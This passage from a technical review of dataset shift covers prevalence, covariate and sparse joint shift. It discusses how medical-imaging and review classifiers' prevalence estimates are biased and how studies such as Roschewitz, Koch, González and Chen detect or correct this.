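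3. Resample the reference set so that it has those class shares.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, the verdict is prevalence shift.
5. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed at the start and now match, the verdict is mixed shift; otherwise it is covariate shift alone.

Step 2 uses class probability matching, an estimator by Wen and colleagues. Under label shift, an input x is Σ_j w_j p(j|x) times as common in the target data as in the source data, where w_j is the ratio of the target share to the source share of class j. Dividing by this factor undoes the shift, so the average of p(i|x) / Σ_j w_j p(j|x) over target images must equal the source share of class i. The method chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying this equality for every class.

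The procedure needs both outputs and features because they respond to different changes. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on two chest X-ray datasets (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), a mammography dataset (EMBED) and a combination of three public collections of retinal photographs. They created the shifts by resampling the test images. They changed the mix of labels to shift prevalence, the share of images from each scanner (or each collection, for the retinal photographs) to shift acquisition, and the share of women to shift the population.

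Tests on the outputs were best at detecting changes in prevalence, while tests on the features detected fewer than half of them on average. Feature tests were better at detecting scanner changes. With 250 EMBED examinations, they detected at least 80% of the acquisition shifts, provided the network had some training, while the output test detected 25%. The output test also detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women in the chest X-ray data.

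Detection also depended on which network supplied the features. A classifier's own features mostly describe what its task requires, and tests using them often missed a change in the share of women. Tests using networks trained on images without labels caught 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. Such a network worked well even if it had been trained only on everyday photographs.

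### How often the verdict was right

For each kind of shift, Roschewitz and colleagues drew a reference set and a test set 200 times and counted the correct verdicts. The reference sets had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography examinations of four images each. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 examinations for mammography.

| Shift | Test images | Correct verdicts |
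|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, average over datasets | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence, average over datasets | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition, average over datasets | 500 (EMBED: 250 examinations) | 89% |
| Share of women and prevalence, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Share of women and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Acquisition and prevalence, retinal | 1,000 | 100% |
| Acquisition and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
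| Acquisition and prevalence, EMBED | 1,000 | 79% |

Average accuracy over all mixed shifts was 85%, raised by a perfect score on the retinal data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses the same three retinal collections and lists them as differing in scanner, prevalence and population at once. One contains high-quality photographs, while the others include many poorer ones, some taken with phones. Telling these collections apart is easier than noticing a new camera in one clinic. PadChest and EMBED are closer to that situation, and there the verdict on mixed shifts was wrong about one time in five.

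That error rate may be acceptable for an alarm that prompts someone to investigate, but it is too high for a system that corrects prevalence automatically, because a system that mistakes a mixed shift for a pure prevalence shift will apply label-shift weights to scores that the scanner has changed.

### When a scanner effect passes for prevalence

The weakest part of the procedure is step 2, which assumes label shift in order to test for it. In the example where a new scanner raises the false-positive rate from 20% to 35.6% and prevalence stays at 10%, the classifier flags 41% of patients instead of 27%, so the output test detects a shift. Step 2 then estimates a prevalence of 30%. The classifier also flags 41% of a reference set resampled to that prevalence, so the outputs now match. The features still differ because the scanner is new, so the procedure diagnoses mixed shift, and the user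 would wrongly report that the disease had become three times as common.

Real models output probabilities rather than flags, so the whole distribution of scores has to match. By the mixture argument in the previous section, the scanner effect goes undetected only if the new scores look like a mixture of the old positive and old negative scores. The match need not be exact. With 2,000 reference images and 1,000 test images, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects only when the largest gap between the two cumulative curves exceeds about 5 percentage points.

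A scanner can also hide a real change in prevalence. If it distorts the scores in a way that no mix of the old classes can reproduce, the outputs will still differ after resampling. The conclusion is then covariate shift alone, even if prevalence has doubled.

The experiments give limited evidence on either problem. The reference and test sets came from the same collections, so a simulated scanner change altered the mix of familiar machines without introducing a new one. The classifier also barely reacted to many of these changes, as the 25% detection rate on EMBED implies. If the scanner doesn't affect the scores, there is no scanner effect for step 2 to attribute to prevalence. The Philips machines in Switzerland, which shifted the scores of both classes substantially, would be a much harder test.

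Two other features of the design make the results look better. The mammography task was to classify breast density, which varies widely among women, rather than to find cancer. A batch of 1,000 screening examinations with a cancer rate of 0.6% would contain about six cancers, and doubling the prevalence would add only about six more, too few to notice in the scores. The method also reaches a verdict of prevalence shift partly by default. The feature tests missed more than half of the pure prevalence shifts, so they would often have found nothing in step 4 even without resampling. The high accuracy for prevalence shifts therefore does not show that the estimates in step 2 were good.

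The procedure also puts every change in the images into one category. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate a new scanner from a new patient population, and suggest adding records such as age, sex and equipment. The distinction matters because software that makes images from different scanners look alike may fix an acquisition shift but does not correct for an older population. The procedure has no separate category for a change in severity. It would classify such a change as covariate shift if the features revealed it, and as prevalence shift if the new mix of patients looked like a blend of the old classes.

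### Two definitions that do not match

The 2024 paper defines label shift as a change in p(y) while p(y|x) stays the same. The standard definition instead keeps p(x|y) the same, as estimators such as class probability matching require. If p(y|x) stayed fixed, predicted probabilities that were correct before a change in prevalence would still be correct after it and would need no adjustment. The paper's formula appears to be a slip, because its experiments resample images by label, which keeps p(x|y) fixed.

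The literature also disagrees about which type of shift a new scanner causes. The 2024 paper and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classify it as covariate shift, which implies that p(y|x) is stable. Butler and colleagues use different imaging equipment as their example of the converse of label shift, in which p(y) stays the same and p(x|y) changes.

The Swiss mammograms support the second view, at least for scores. Among women with a score of 23 or more, 2.4% of those examined on Siemens machines had cancer, compared with 8% on Philips machines, so the chance of disease given the score differed between machines. For whole images, there is almost nothing to compare, because an image usually shows which kind of machine made it and so hardly any x occurs on both. Calling a scanner change "covariate shift" does not make it safe to leave a classifier's predictions uncorrected.

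### Photographs of the eye and alarms without harm

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) asked how quickly a manufacturer could detect a shift in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They used 130,486 photographs from several Californian hospitals and simulated a hospital with worse images by keeping only photographs that graders had rated "adequate", the lowest usable grade.

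They compared a test on the classifier's outputs, a kernel test on learned features, and a test that trains a second network to tell source images from target images. If that network succeeds on images it has not seen, the two sets differ. The second-network test worked best. After training on 1,000 images, it detected the fall in quality 81% of the time with 100 test images and every time with 500, while the kernel test detected it 42% of the time with 500. The output test did well when the target patients had other eye diseases, which plausibly affected the predictions, but lagged on most other shifts.

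The kernel test's poor performance seems to contradict the 2024 results on chest X-rays and mammograms, where such tests did well. The results probably differ because Koch and colleagues trained their features from scratch for each comparison, while Roschewitz and colleagues used networks pretrained on large image collections. Training a new network for every batch of images also takes a lot of computation, so the identification procedure avoids it.

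Koch and colleagues stress that a shift need not make a classifier worse. Judging by their figures, it may also bias a prevalence estimate only slightly. On all the images, the classifier had a sensitivity of 66% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On the adequate images, the sensitivity was the same and the false-positive rate was 3%. If 14% of the patients have retinopathy that needs referral, roughly the share in this dataset, the classifier flags 11.8% of the adequate images. With the error rates from all the images, the prevalence estimate is (0.118 − 0.02) / (0.66 − 0.02) = 15.3%. The extra false positives matter more when the disease is rarer. At a true prevalence of 5%, the estimate is 6.5%.

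Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated detection from harm more directly. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or changing the contrast, and ran two public classifiers on the altered images. Tests on the features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and tests on the outputs in 52%. They then changed the features in a direction that the last layer of each classifier ignores, which left every output unchanged. The feature test raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never did.

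A prevalence estimate depends only on the outputs, so in those six cases it would have been as good as before. The identification procedure would classify the same change as covariate shift and discourage a correction that was still valid. Output tests cannot fully replace the feature test, though. Badea and colleagues found that changes in the average predicted probability best predicted the increase in one measure of prediction error, but the feature test was better at predicting losses in AUC. Both classifiers also fell short on these images of the quality threshold set before the experiment, so the exact rates may not carry over to better classifiers.

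### A silent trial at twelve British screening sites

In real deployments, several of these changes happen at once. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography software at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The software read 9,266 cases without influencing anyone's care. The researchers had chosen its threshold from historical data, mostly from 2016.

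After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had aimed for a gap of at most two percentage points. They raised the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 for both the historical and the new images, so the software's ability to rank cases had not suffered.

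The scanner was one suspected cause. In the historical data, the software recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. Its overall sensitivity in those data was 54.1%, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, and its false-positive rate was 5.7%. With these error rates, a recall rate of 10.9% corresponds to a prevalence of 10.7%, but the actual prevalence among all the women was 1.7%. Some of the difference in recall rates between the two scanners may reflect the services that owned them, since each service had its own threshold.

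Kelly and colleagues list two other changes over those eight years. Human readers had become more cautious about recalling women, and the mix of cases had changed. They could not measure how much each contributed. Because cancer diagnoses take time to arrive, they reset the threshold using recall rates alone. Like aligning the scores, this assumes that a higher recall rate does not come from more cancer. That assumption did not quite hold even within the trial, because cancer was more common after the reset than before it.

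Hospitals can sometimes make the label-shift assumption hold. If a clinic runs the old and new machines side by side for a few weeks and assigns patients to them without regard to their condition, prevalence is the same on both, apart from chance. Any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the machines, so the clinic can measure it without new labels. It can then align the new scores to the old ones and keep using the old error rates to track prevalence.

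Alignment works if the new machine raises or lowers everyone's scores but keeps their order. If the machine also makes cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue, alignment restores the flagged rate but not the sensitivity. This may have happened on the Philips machines, where the software caught 77% of cancers even with a threshold chosen for them alone, compared with 88% on Siemens machines with their own threshold. But the Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers and has a confidence interval of 60% to 90%, so the difference could be due to chance.

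## Errors in estimated prevalence when label shift holds only roughly

Milder cases, new testing rules and new scanners all distort a prevalence estimate by changing the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate, while the confusion-matrix estimator still uses the source values.

Let s and f be the source rates, s′ and f′ the actual rates in the target data, and π the true prevalence. The classifier flags a share s′π + f′(1 − π) of target patients. If the rates had not changed, it would have flagged sπ + f(1 − π), and the estimate would have been exactly π. The estimator divides by s − f, so the bias is the difference between the two shares divided by s − f:

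bias = [π × (s′ − s) + (1 − π) × (f′ − f)] / (s − f)

One explanation of the 41% flagged rate is that the true prevalence was 42% and milder cases had lowered the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70. The formula then gives an error of 0.42 × (−0.20) / 0.70 = −0.12, so the estimated prevalence is 30%, 12 points too low.

When a disease is rare, a change in the false-positive rate shifts the estimated prevalence far more than an equal change in sensitivity. At a true prevalence of 1%, a rise of 0.02 in the same classifier's false-positive rate adds 0.99 × 0.02 / 0.70 = 2.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 3.8%. A fall of 0.02 in sensitivity would lower the estimate by only 0.03 points.

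The estimate is a straight-line function of the true prevalence:

estimate = π × (s′ − f′) / (s − f) + (f′ − f) / (s − f)

The new scanner in the previous section raised the sensitivity to 93% and the false-positive rate to 26%. The estimate is then 0.96 × π + 8.6%, where π is the true prevalence, so a hospital where nobody had the disease would report a prevalence of 8.6%. Estimated changes in prevalence would still be nearly right, as long as the sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed at their new values.

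### A limit on the error

The total variation distance between two distributions is the most that the probability of any set of outcomes can differ between them. If the distance between the source and target distributions of ill patients' X-rays is 0.05, the classifier's sensitivity can change by at most 0.05, because sensitivity is the probability that an ill patient's X-ray is in the set the classifier flags.

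Suppose that p(x|y) moves by at most e in each class. Then both s′ − s and f′ − f lie between −e and e. The numerator of the bias formula is a weighted average of the two, so it also lies between −e and e, and

|bias| ≤ e / (s − f)

If the classifier's true positive rate s and false positive rate f each change by at most e in deployment, the error in estimated prevalence is at most e/(s − f). With e = 0.05, that is 7.1 percentage points if s − f is 0.7, and 16.7 points if it is 0.3. The error reaches this limit when both rates move by e in the same direction, as can happen with a scanner that raises everyone's scores.

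For whole images, e can be useless, because if every image shows which machine made it, the distance between images from two machines is 1. But the argument also works when x is the classifier's output, and condensing the images to that output cannot increase the distance.

The limit favors the threshold with the largest s − f, but for a rare disease a stricter threshold may be better. Suppose the false-positive rate rises by a tenth of its value at every threshold. At a prevalence of 1%, a threshold with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% gives an estimate 2.8 percentage points too high. A threshold with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1% gives an estimate 0.2 points too high.

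With more than two classes, the error is C⁻¹(C′ − C)π, where C′ holds the actual error rates in the target data. The counterpart of s − f is the smallest singular value of C. It measures how far the distribution of outputs moves, at the least, when the class shares move by a distance of one. If the outputs move by at most e within each class, the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true class shares is at most √2 × e divided by this value. (The √2 covers the worst case, in which one output gains e and another loses e.)

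For the classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the smallest singular value is 0.69, close to s − f. For the earlier classifier that separates severe, mild and no disease, it is 0.33, because the outputs for mild cases resemble those for a mixture of severe cases and healthy people. With e = 0.05, the limit on the distance is 0.10 for the first classifier and 0.21 for the second. Treating subtypes as classes removes the error caused by changes in the subtype mix, but makes the estimate more sensitive to any change within the subtypes.

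### Six estimators on product reviews

These limits describe the worst case. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) compared how six estimators perform in practice under several kinds of shift. The estimators had to predict the share of positive reviews among Amazon reviews of books and electronics. In most experiments, they counted four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative, and dropped three-star reviews. Each estimator used a logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on 5,000 reviews, and was tested on samples of 500. They drew 50 test samples for each setting and repeated each experiment ten times with new training data.

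The simplest of the six estimators, classify and count, uses the share of reviews that the classifier flags as its estimate. The confusion-matrix estimator corrects that share. Two others use predicted probabilities instead of yes/no predictions. One averages the probabilities, which covariate shift would justify, and the other corrects that average. DyS finds the mixture of the positive and negative score histograms that best fits the target histogram. The last is expectation-maximization (EM).

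The table gives the average error in percentage points. The first column covers a rise or fall of 50 points in the positive share, averaged over many training shares. In the other columns, half of the training reviews were positive.

| Estimator | Only the positive share changes, by 50 points | Electronics to books, 50% positive in both | Share of books rises by 50 points, positive share from 50% to 75% | Electronics to books, positive share from 50% to 75% |
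|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 16.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 23.1 |
| Confusion matrix | 8.8 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Average probability | 16.1 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| Corrected average probability | 3.9 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| DyS | 2.9 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| EM | 2.7 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 23.6 |

EM was the best estimator under pure label shift and the worst when a classifier trained only on electronics reviews was applied only to book reviews. It probably did badly on the book reviews because it treats the predicted probabilities as correct, and this classifier had no book reviews in its training data. The average predicted probability did best there, but partly because it tends to stay near the source prevalence, which was also the true prevalence in that test, so repeating the source prevalence would have given no error.

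The methods designed for label shift still worked well when the change of products was less extreme. In the third column, four of them had errors of 3 to 4 points, about twice their errors when the product mix stayed the same. When the products changed completely and the positive share changed too, every method was off by about 19 points or more.

Averaging predicted probabilities may give an unreliable prevalence estimate even under covariate shift, the kind of shift that suits this method. Tasche cites Storkey's warning that predicted probabilities may be badly biased for inputs that are common in the target data but rare in the source data.

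The confusion-matrix estimator's large error in the first column came mainly from occasional extreme failures. These occurred when 2% or 98% of the training reviews were positive, which left few examples of one class for estimating an error rate. The denominator s − f was below 0.05 in 46 of the 100 worst cases. González and colleagues report that without the extreme cases, the method would have performed about as well as DyS or the corrected average probability.

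#### When only one class changes

Another experiment used reviews to reproduce the effect of a changing mix of mild and severe cases. In training, half of the reviews were positive, and two-thirds of the positive ones were about books. González and colleagues then changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive book reviews. Under this design, when 25% of reviews were positive, all of the positive ones were about electronics, and when 75% were positive, 89% of the positive ones were about books.

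The estimators designed for label shift got worse, while the two that make no correction got better. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive book reviews, 75% of positive electronics reviews and 15% of negative reviews, giving it a sensitivity of 85% on the training mix. If 25% of the reviews in deployment are positive, all of them for electronics, it flags 30% of reviews. With the training mix of positives it would have flagged 32.5%, so the uncorrected count is now closer to the true 25%. The confusion-matrix estimator would have been exactly right with the training mix, but now returns (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 21.4%. The uncorrected count improves only because missed positives and false positives partly cancel, and González and colleagues warn against crediting the method for this.

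The definition of a positive review also changed between training and testing. With equal numbers of reviews at each star rating, 60% are positive if three-star reviews count as positive and 40% if they don't. The reviews are the same under both definitions, so an estimator that is right under the first still returns 60% under the second, an error of 20 points. A change in the clinical definition of a disease would cause the same kind of error in prevalence estimated from unlabeled patient records.

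All of these results come from one collection of reviews and one simple type of classifier. RLSbench, covered later, compares estimators on 560 shifts.

### Contaminated target data

Theoretical work on robustness asks how much an estimate can suffer from a small departure from label shift. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies target data that contain some cases from outside the model:

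q(x) = λ₀ × r(x) + λ₁ × p(x|y=1) + … + λₖ × p(x|y=k)

Here λ₀ is the share of foreign cases, and r can be any distribution, such as patients with a new disease or corrupted images. The aim is to recover the class shares among the remaining cases, βᵢ = λᵢ / (1 − λ₀). If the source class distributions are known exactly, the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM computes, satisfies

C × (total error)² ≤ λ₀ + [k log(n/k) + ξ] / n

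with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ). The total error is the sum of the absolute errors in the k class shares, n is the number of target cases, and C is a positive constant that is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart.

With enough data, the last term disappears and the error grows at most in proportion to the square root of λ₀, whatever the foreign cases look like. Lecestre notes that an earlier guarantee, by Dussap and colleagues, protected only against a specific kind of contamination. A similar bound covers small errors in the class distributions and slight changes in them between source and target data. But the constants in the proofs run to 2.1 million, so the result shows how fast the error can grow without giving a useful estimate of its size at a given hospital.

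The square root reflects a real weakness of EM. Suppose the three-score classifier from the section on testing the assumption, where high scores occur in 70% of positives and 10% of negatives, also has a rare "very high" score that occurs only among positives in the source data. In a target population where nobody has the disease, 1% of the images are faulty and get this score. Under the model, only positive patients can have a very high score, so the EM estimate must be above zero. It is about 5.6%, and with 4% faulty images it rises to about 12.6%. The confusion-matrix estimator, counting high and very high scores as positive, gives 1.5% and 6% in the same two cases.

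Lecestre presents the bound as support for an earlier finding by Saerens and colleagues that EM was more robust than the confusion matrix in simulations. The bound shows that light contamination cannot make EM's error arbitrarily large, but it does not compare the two methods. Developers can reduce the problem by not letting the classifier predict probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

### When EM stays right and the confusion matrix does not

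EM does have one advantage, mentioned earlier: it stays right as long as the ratio R(x) = p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0) does not change at any x. Tasche calls this condition an invariant density ratio. As the number of target cases grows, EM approaches the value of q that solves

average over target cases of (R(x) − 1) / (1 + q × (R(x) − 1)) = 0

The source data enter this equation only through R. If the new distributions of positives and negatives, h₁ and h₀, still have the ratio h₁/h₀ = R and the true prevalence is q, the density of the target inputs is h₀ × (1 + q × (R − 1)). Multiplying the term being averaged by this density cancels the denominator and leaves h₀ × (R − 1), which equals h₁ − h₀. Both distributions sum to 1, so the average is zero and the true prevalence solves the equation. Estimators that use s and f can be wrong in this case, because those rates can change even when R does not.

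Tasche illustrated this with a score that is normally distributed in each class, with the two means two standard deviations apart. He calculated what each estimator would return with unlimited data, first after a shift that kept the ratio and then after one that replaced it with its square root. After the second shift, a score that used to multiply the odds of disease by nine multiplies them by three.

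| True prevalence | Same ratio: confusion matrix | Same ratio: EM | Square root of ratio: confusion matrix | Square root of ratio: EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 5% | 18.5% | 16.3% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 30% | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 50% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 92.5% | 95% | 79.6% | 82.6% |

In the first case, EM is exactly right, but its advantage is small because the confusion-matrix estimate is off by less than three points. In the second case, both methods are badly wrong at extreme prevalences. The classifier's sensitivity fell from 84% to about 72%, and its false-positive rate rose from 16% to 26%. At a prevalence of 50%, the effects of these two changes nearly cancel, as the bias formula predicts. At 1%, almost all the error comes from the higher false-positive rate.

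Few of the causes of shift in the earlier sections would keep the ratio fixed. Testing only people with certain symptoms usually changes it. In the fever example, infected people in the whole population were five times as likely as uninfected people to have a fever, but among those who took a test, they were only 2.3 times as likely. A change that makes cases milder and leaves healthy people the same also changes the ratio. Blurrier images might affect both classes in a way that keeps the ratio fixed, but they might just as well make each score less informative, as in Tasche's second case.

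### Reporting a range

Since unlabeled data cannot show how far the error rates have moved, a hospital can state how much movement it is prepared to allow and report every prevalence that fits. If both rates may have moved by up to e, the range is

estimate ± e / (s − f)

cut off at 0% and 100%. In the 41% example, a tolerance of 0.02 gives 27% to 33%, 0.05 gives 23% to 37%, and 0.10 gives 16% to 44%. The range is no wider than it needs to be. For any prevalence inside it, some equal change in both rates within the tolerance would produce exactly the observed flagged rate.

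Sensitivity and the false-positive rate often need different tolerances. Suppose doctors expect milder cases and put the sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95, and the false-positive rate between 0.15 and 0.25. For a fixed flagged rate, the estimated prevalence falls as either rate rises. The lowest estimate uses both upper limits, (0.41 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 23%, and the highest uses both lower limits, (0.41 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15) = 47%. This range includes the 42% prevalence of the milder-cases explanation. It excludes the explanation with 10% prevalence, which required a false-positive rate of 35.6%.

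Sampling error widens the range. With 10,000 target patients, the 95% interval for the flagged rate is about 40% to 42%, and the range becomes 21% to 49%. With a million patients, the range would be close to 23% to 47%, but no number of patients would make it narrower than that. Uncertainty in the source rates widens it further, especially if the hospital measured the false-positive rate on few healthy people.

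The tolerance should be based on how much the rates have varied before. In the Swiss mammograms, moving from Siemens to GE machines changed the sensitivity and the false-positive rate by less than one percentage point each, while moving to Philips changed them by 25 and more than 18 points, respectively. A tolerance of 0.01 may be reasonable for a similar machine from another maker, but there is little reason to expect it to cover an unfamiliar one.

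The target data can also show that a tolerance is too small. In the example where 40% of patients scored low, 30% middle and 30% high, one threshold gave an estimate of 33% and the other 50%, each with s − f = 0.6. The ranges around these estimates overlap only if e is at least 0.05, so any smaller tolerance is inconsistent with the data. Agreement between thresholds doesn't prove that a small tolerance is enough, because the scores of milder cases can resemble a blend of the old classes' scores.

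Often the hospital only needs to know whether prevalence is above some level. If it would open an extra ward at 20% and the estimate is 30%, the decision changes only if shifts in the true-positive and false-positive rates have added at least (0.30 − 0.20) × 0.70 = 0.07 to the flagged rate. For example, both rates could have risen by 7 points, or the false-positive rate alone by about 9. Doctors can judge more easily whether rises of that size are likely than whether label shift holds. For a rare disease, the classifier may not be able to settle the question. If the estimate is 1% and the tolerance is 0.02, the true prevalence could be anywhere from 0% to 3.9%.

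## Sparse joint shift: labels and a few features change together

A hospital can report a range of prevalences without knowing why its classifier's error rates changed. If it knows which patient characteristic changed, it can often narrow the range to a single estimate. In the mammography example, it could estimate prevalence separately for women with and without dense breasts. The overall estimate stays correct even if the share of women with dense breasts and the cancer rate in each group both change, as long as images with and without cancer look the same as before within each group.

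In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) turned this condition into a general assumption called sparse joint shift (SJS) and proposed a way to use it when the shifted features are unknown.

### Definition and special cases

Suppose x has d features. Write x_I for the features that shift and x_R for the rest. The source and target data are under m-SJS if, for some set I of at most m features,

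q(x_R | x_I, y) = p(x_R | x_I, y)

The label and the shifted features may change together in any way. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cancer classifier trained on health records from developed countries and used in a developing one, where there are more young patients and cancer is more common among the elderly. This is 1-SJS, with age as the shifted feature, if the rest of the record has the same distribution in both settings for patients of the same age and diagnosis.

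The importance weight then depends only on the label and the shifted features, because the factor for the other features cancels:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = q(x_I, y) / p(x_I, y)

If no feature shifts, the condition becomes q(x|y) = p(x|y), so label shift is 0-SJS. Sparse covariate shift is another special case, in which the distribution of a few features changes and everything else, including the label, keeps its distribution given those features. This happens, for example, when a census is taken after many people have moved from one city to another and nothing else has changed, or when a testing rule is based only on fever. Covariate shift that involves many features is generally not SJS.

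Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, widens the definition so that x_I can be any summary of the features, such as the number of symptoms a patient reports. He also requires that whatever occurs in the target data can occur in the source data. SJS can therefore describe a new mix of familiar scanners, but not a scanner absent from the source data. It also doesn't cover a change in severity unless a recorded feature captures it.

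### Two age groups with different changes in prevalence

Chen and colleagues simulated SJS with Israeli COVID-19 test records from January 2022. Both the source and the target data contained equal numbers of older and younger people. In the source data, 40% of each group tested positive, compared with 80% of the older group and 50% of the younger group in the target data.

| Group | Share of source | Share of target | True weight | Weight under label shift |
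|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged, positive | 20% | 40% | 2 | 1.63 |
| Young, positive | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| Aged, negative | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Young, negative | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Label shift allows only one weight per class. Overall positivity rose from 40% to 65%, so the weights are 0.65/0.40 = 1.63 for everyone who tested positive and 0.35/0.60 = 0.58 for everyone who tested negative.

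Within each age group, however, label shift holds. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of aged positives, 20% of young positives and 5% of negatives of either age. Its overall sensitivity in the source data is 40%. In the target data it flags 49% of the aged, 12.5% of the young and 30.75% of everyone. With the overall error rates, the confusion-matrix estimator gives (0.3075 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 74%, nine points too high. With group-specific rates, it gives

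- aged: (0.49 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 80%
- young: (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 50%

The average of the two is the correct 65%. Tasche proves more generally that if each group's matrix of error rates has an inverse, the target inputs determine the class shares in every group.

Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. The denominator for the young is only 0.15, so a two-point error in their flagged rate moves their estimated prevalence by 13 points. With 500 young patients in the target data, the standard error of that prevalence estimate would be about 10 points, and with 5,000 it would be about 3.

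Tasche also extends the correction of individual predictions. Under SJS, the odds for a patient change by the ratio of target to source odds in that patient's group:

q(y=1|x) / q(y=0|x) = [p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x)] × [q(y=1|x_I) / q(y=0|x_I)] / [p(y=1|x_I) / p(y=0|x_I)]

In the simulation, the odds of a positive test rose 6-fold among the aged, from 2:3 to 4:1, and 1.5-fold among the young, from 2:3 to 1:1. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% should therefore have a corrected risk of 72% if aged and 39% if young. The label-shift correction would give 54% in either case.

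### When the target inputs determine the answer

The age example assumes that the hospital knows which feature shifted. If it doesn't, two explanations that blame different features may fit the same data. Chen and colleagues provide such a case without presenting it as one. They describe a shift with two yes/no features to prove that SJS can be neither label shift nor covariate shift, but its target inputs also fit a second explanation:

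| | Source | Target, explanation 1 | Target, explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| Feature A, ill / healthy | 10% / 70% | 50% / 50% | 10% / 70% |
| Feature B, ill / healthy | 20% / 60% | 20% / 60% | 36% / 36% |

Within each class, A and B are independent. In both explanations, A occurs in 50% of target patients and B in 36%, independently of each other, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish a prevalence of 60% from one of 33%. Both explanations satisfy 1-SJS, with A as the shifted feature in explanation 1 and B in explanation 2.

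The identifiability theorem of Chen and colleagues gives a condition that rules this out. Take the true set I and any rival set J of at most m features, and fix the values of all the features in both sets. For each class i, the source data then give a function of the remaining features, p(remaining features, fixed values, y=i). These functions must be linearly independent, meaning that no class's function is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, the remaining features must be distributed differently among ill and healthy people who have the same values of the features in I and J.

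The proof is short. Once the features in I and J have fixed values, each explanation assigns one weight to each class, w_i or w′_i. Both explanations must produce the same target inputs, so

Σ_i p(remaining features, fixed values, y=i) × (w_i − w′_i) = 0

for every value of the remaining features. If the functions are linearly independent, this is possible only if w_i = w′_i for every class, so the two explanations are the same.

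I and J can together contain up to 2m features. If they contain all d features, none remain, so each class's function is a single number, and one number is always a multiple of another. Chen and colleagues say that the condition fails when m is more than half of d. The example with A and B shows that exactly half can also be too many. A third feature would distinguish the two explanations in that example if its distribution within each class stayed fixed. If it occurred in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, it would occur in 52% of target patients under the first explanation and 33% under the second.

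For two classes, Tasche restates the condition as requiring the remaining features to add information about the label beyond what I and J give. His lemma requires this only for some patients, but his theorem requires it in every group. If a blood marker separates ill from healthy people only among the old, and no other feature does so among the young, the prevalence among the young stays undetermined. SJS also cannot help when the shifted features carry all the diagnostic information, because the remaining features then cannot be used to estimate prevalence.

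### SEES: matching the target inputs with a few features

Chen and colleagues designed SEES mainly to estimate how much a classifier's accuracy falls in deployment, but the weights it uses for this also give the target class shares. The method has three steps.

1. Find weights w(x, y) that make the source data resemble the target data. The reweighted source inputs, Σ_y w(x, y) × p(x, y), should be as close as possible to q(x), and w may depend on the label and at most m features.
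2. Estimate the change in the classifier's average loss as the average of (w − 1) × loss over the labeled source cases. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, this is the fall in accuracy.
3. Report the features that the weights depend on as the explanation of the change.

SEES-d, the version for discrete features, tries every set J of m features. For each set of 2m features that contains J, it compares how often each combination of feature values and classifier output occurs in the target data and in the reweighted source data. For a fixed J, it finds the best weights by linear regression. It then selects the J with the smallest total squared difference. Sets of 2m features are large enough because the true set and any other candidate together contain at most that many.

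In the example with age groups, suppose SEES-d tests sex as the shifted feature and sex is unrelated to age. Weights based on sex and the label would leave positives equally common among older and younger people. But the flagged rates of 49% and 12.5% imply prevalences of 80% and 50%, so these weights cannot fit. Weights based on age and the label fit exactly. Simply searching for features whose own distribution changed would have missed the shifted features in the COVID-19 simulation, where most features other than age and sex changed because infection became more common.

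Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough data, SEES-d selects the right features with high probability, and that the error in its weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample sizes. The proof assumes that SJS holds exactly and that the classifier's output separates the classes within every group.

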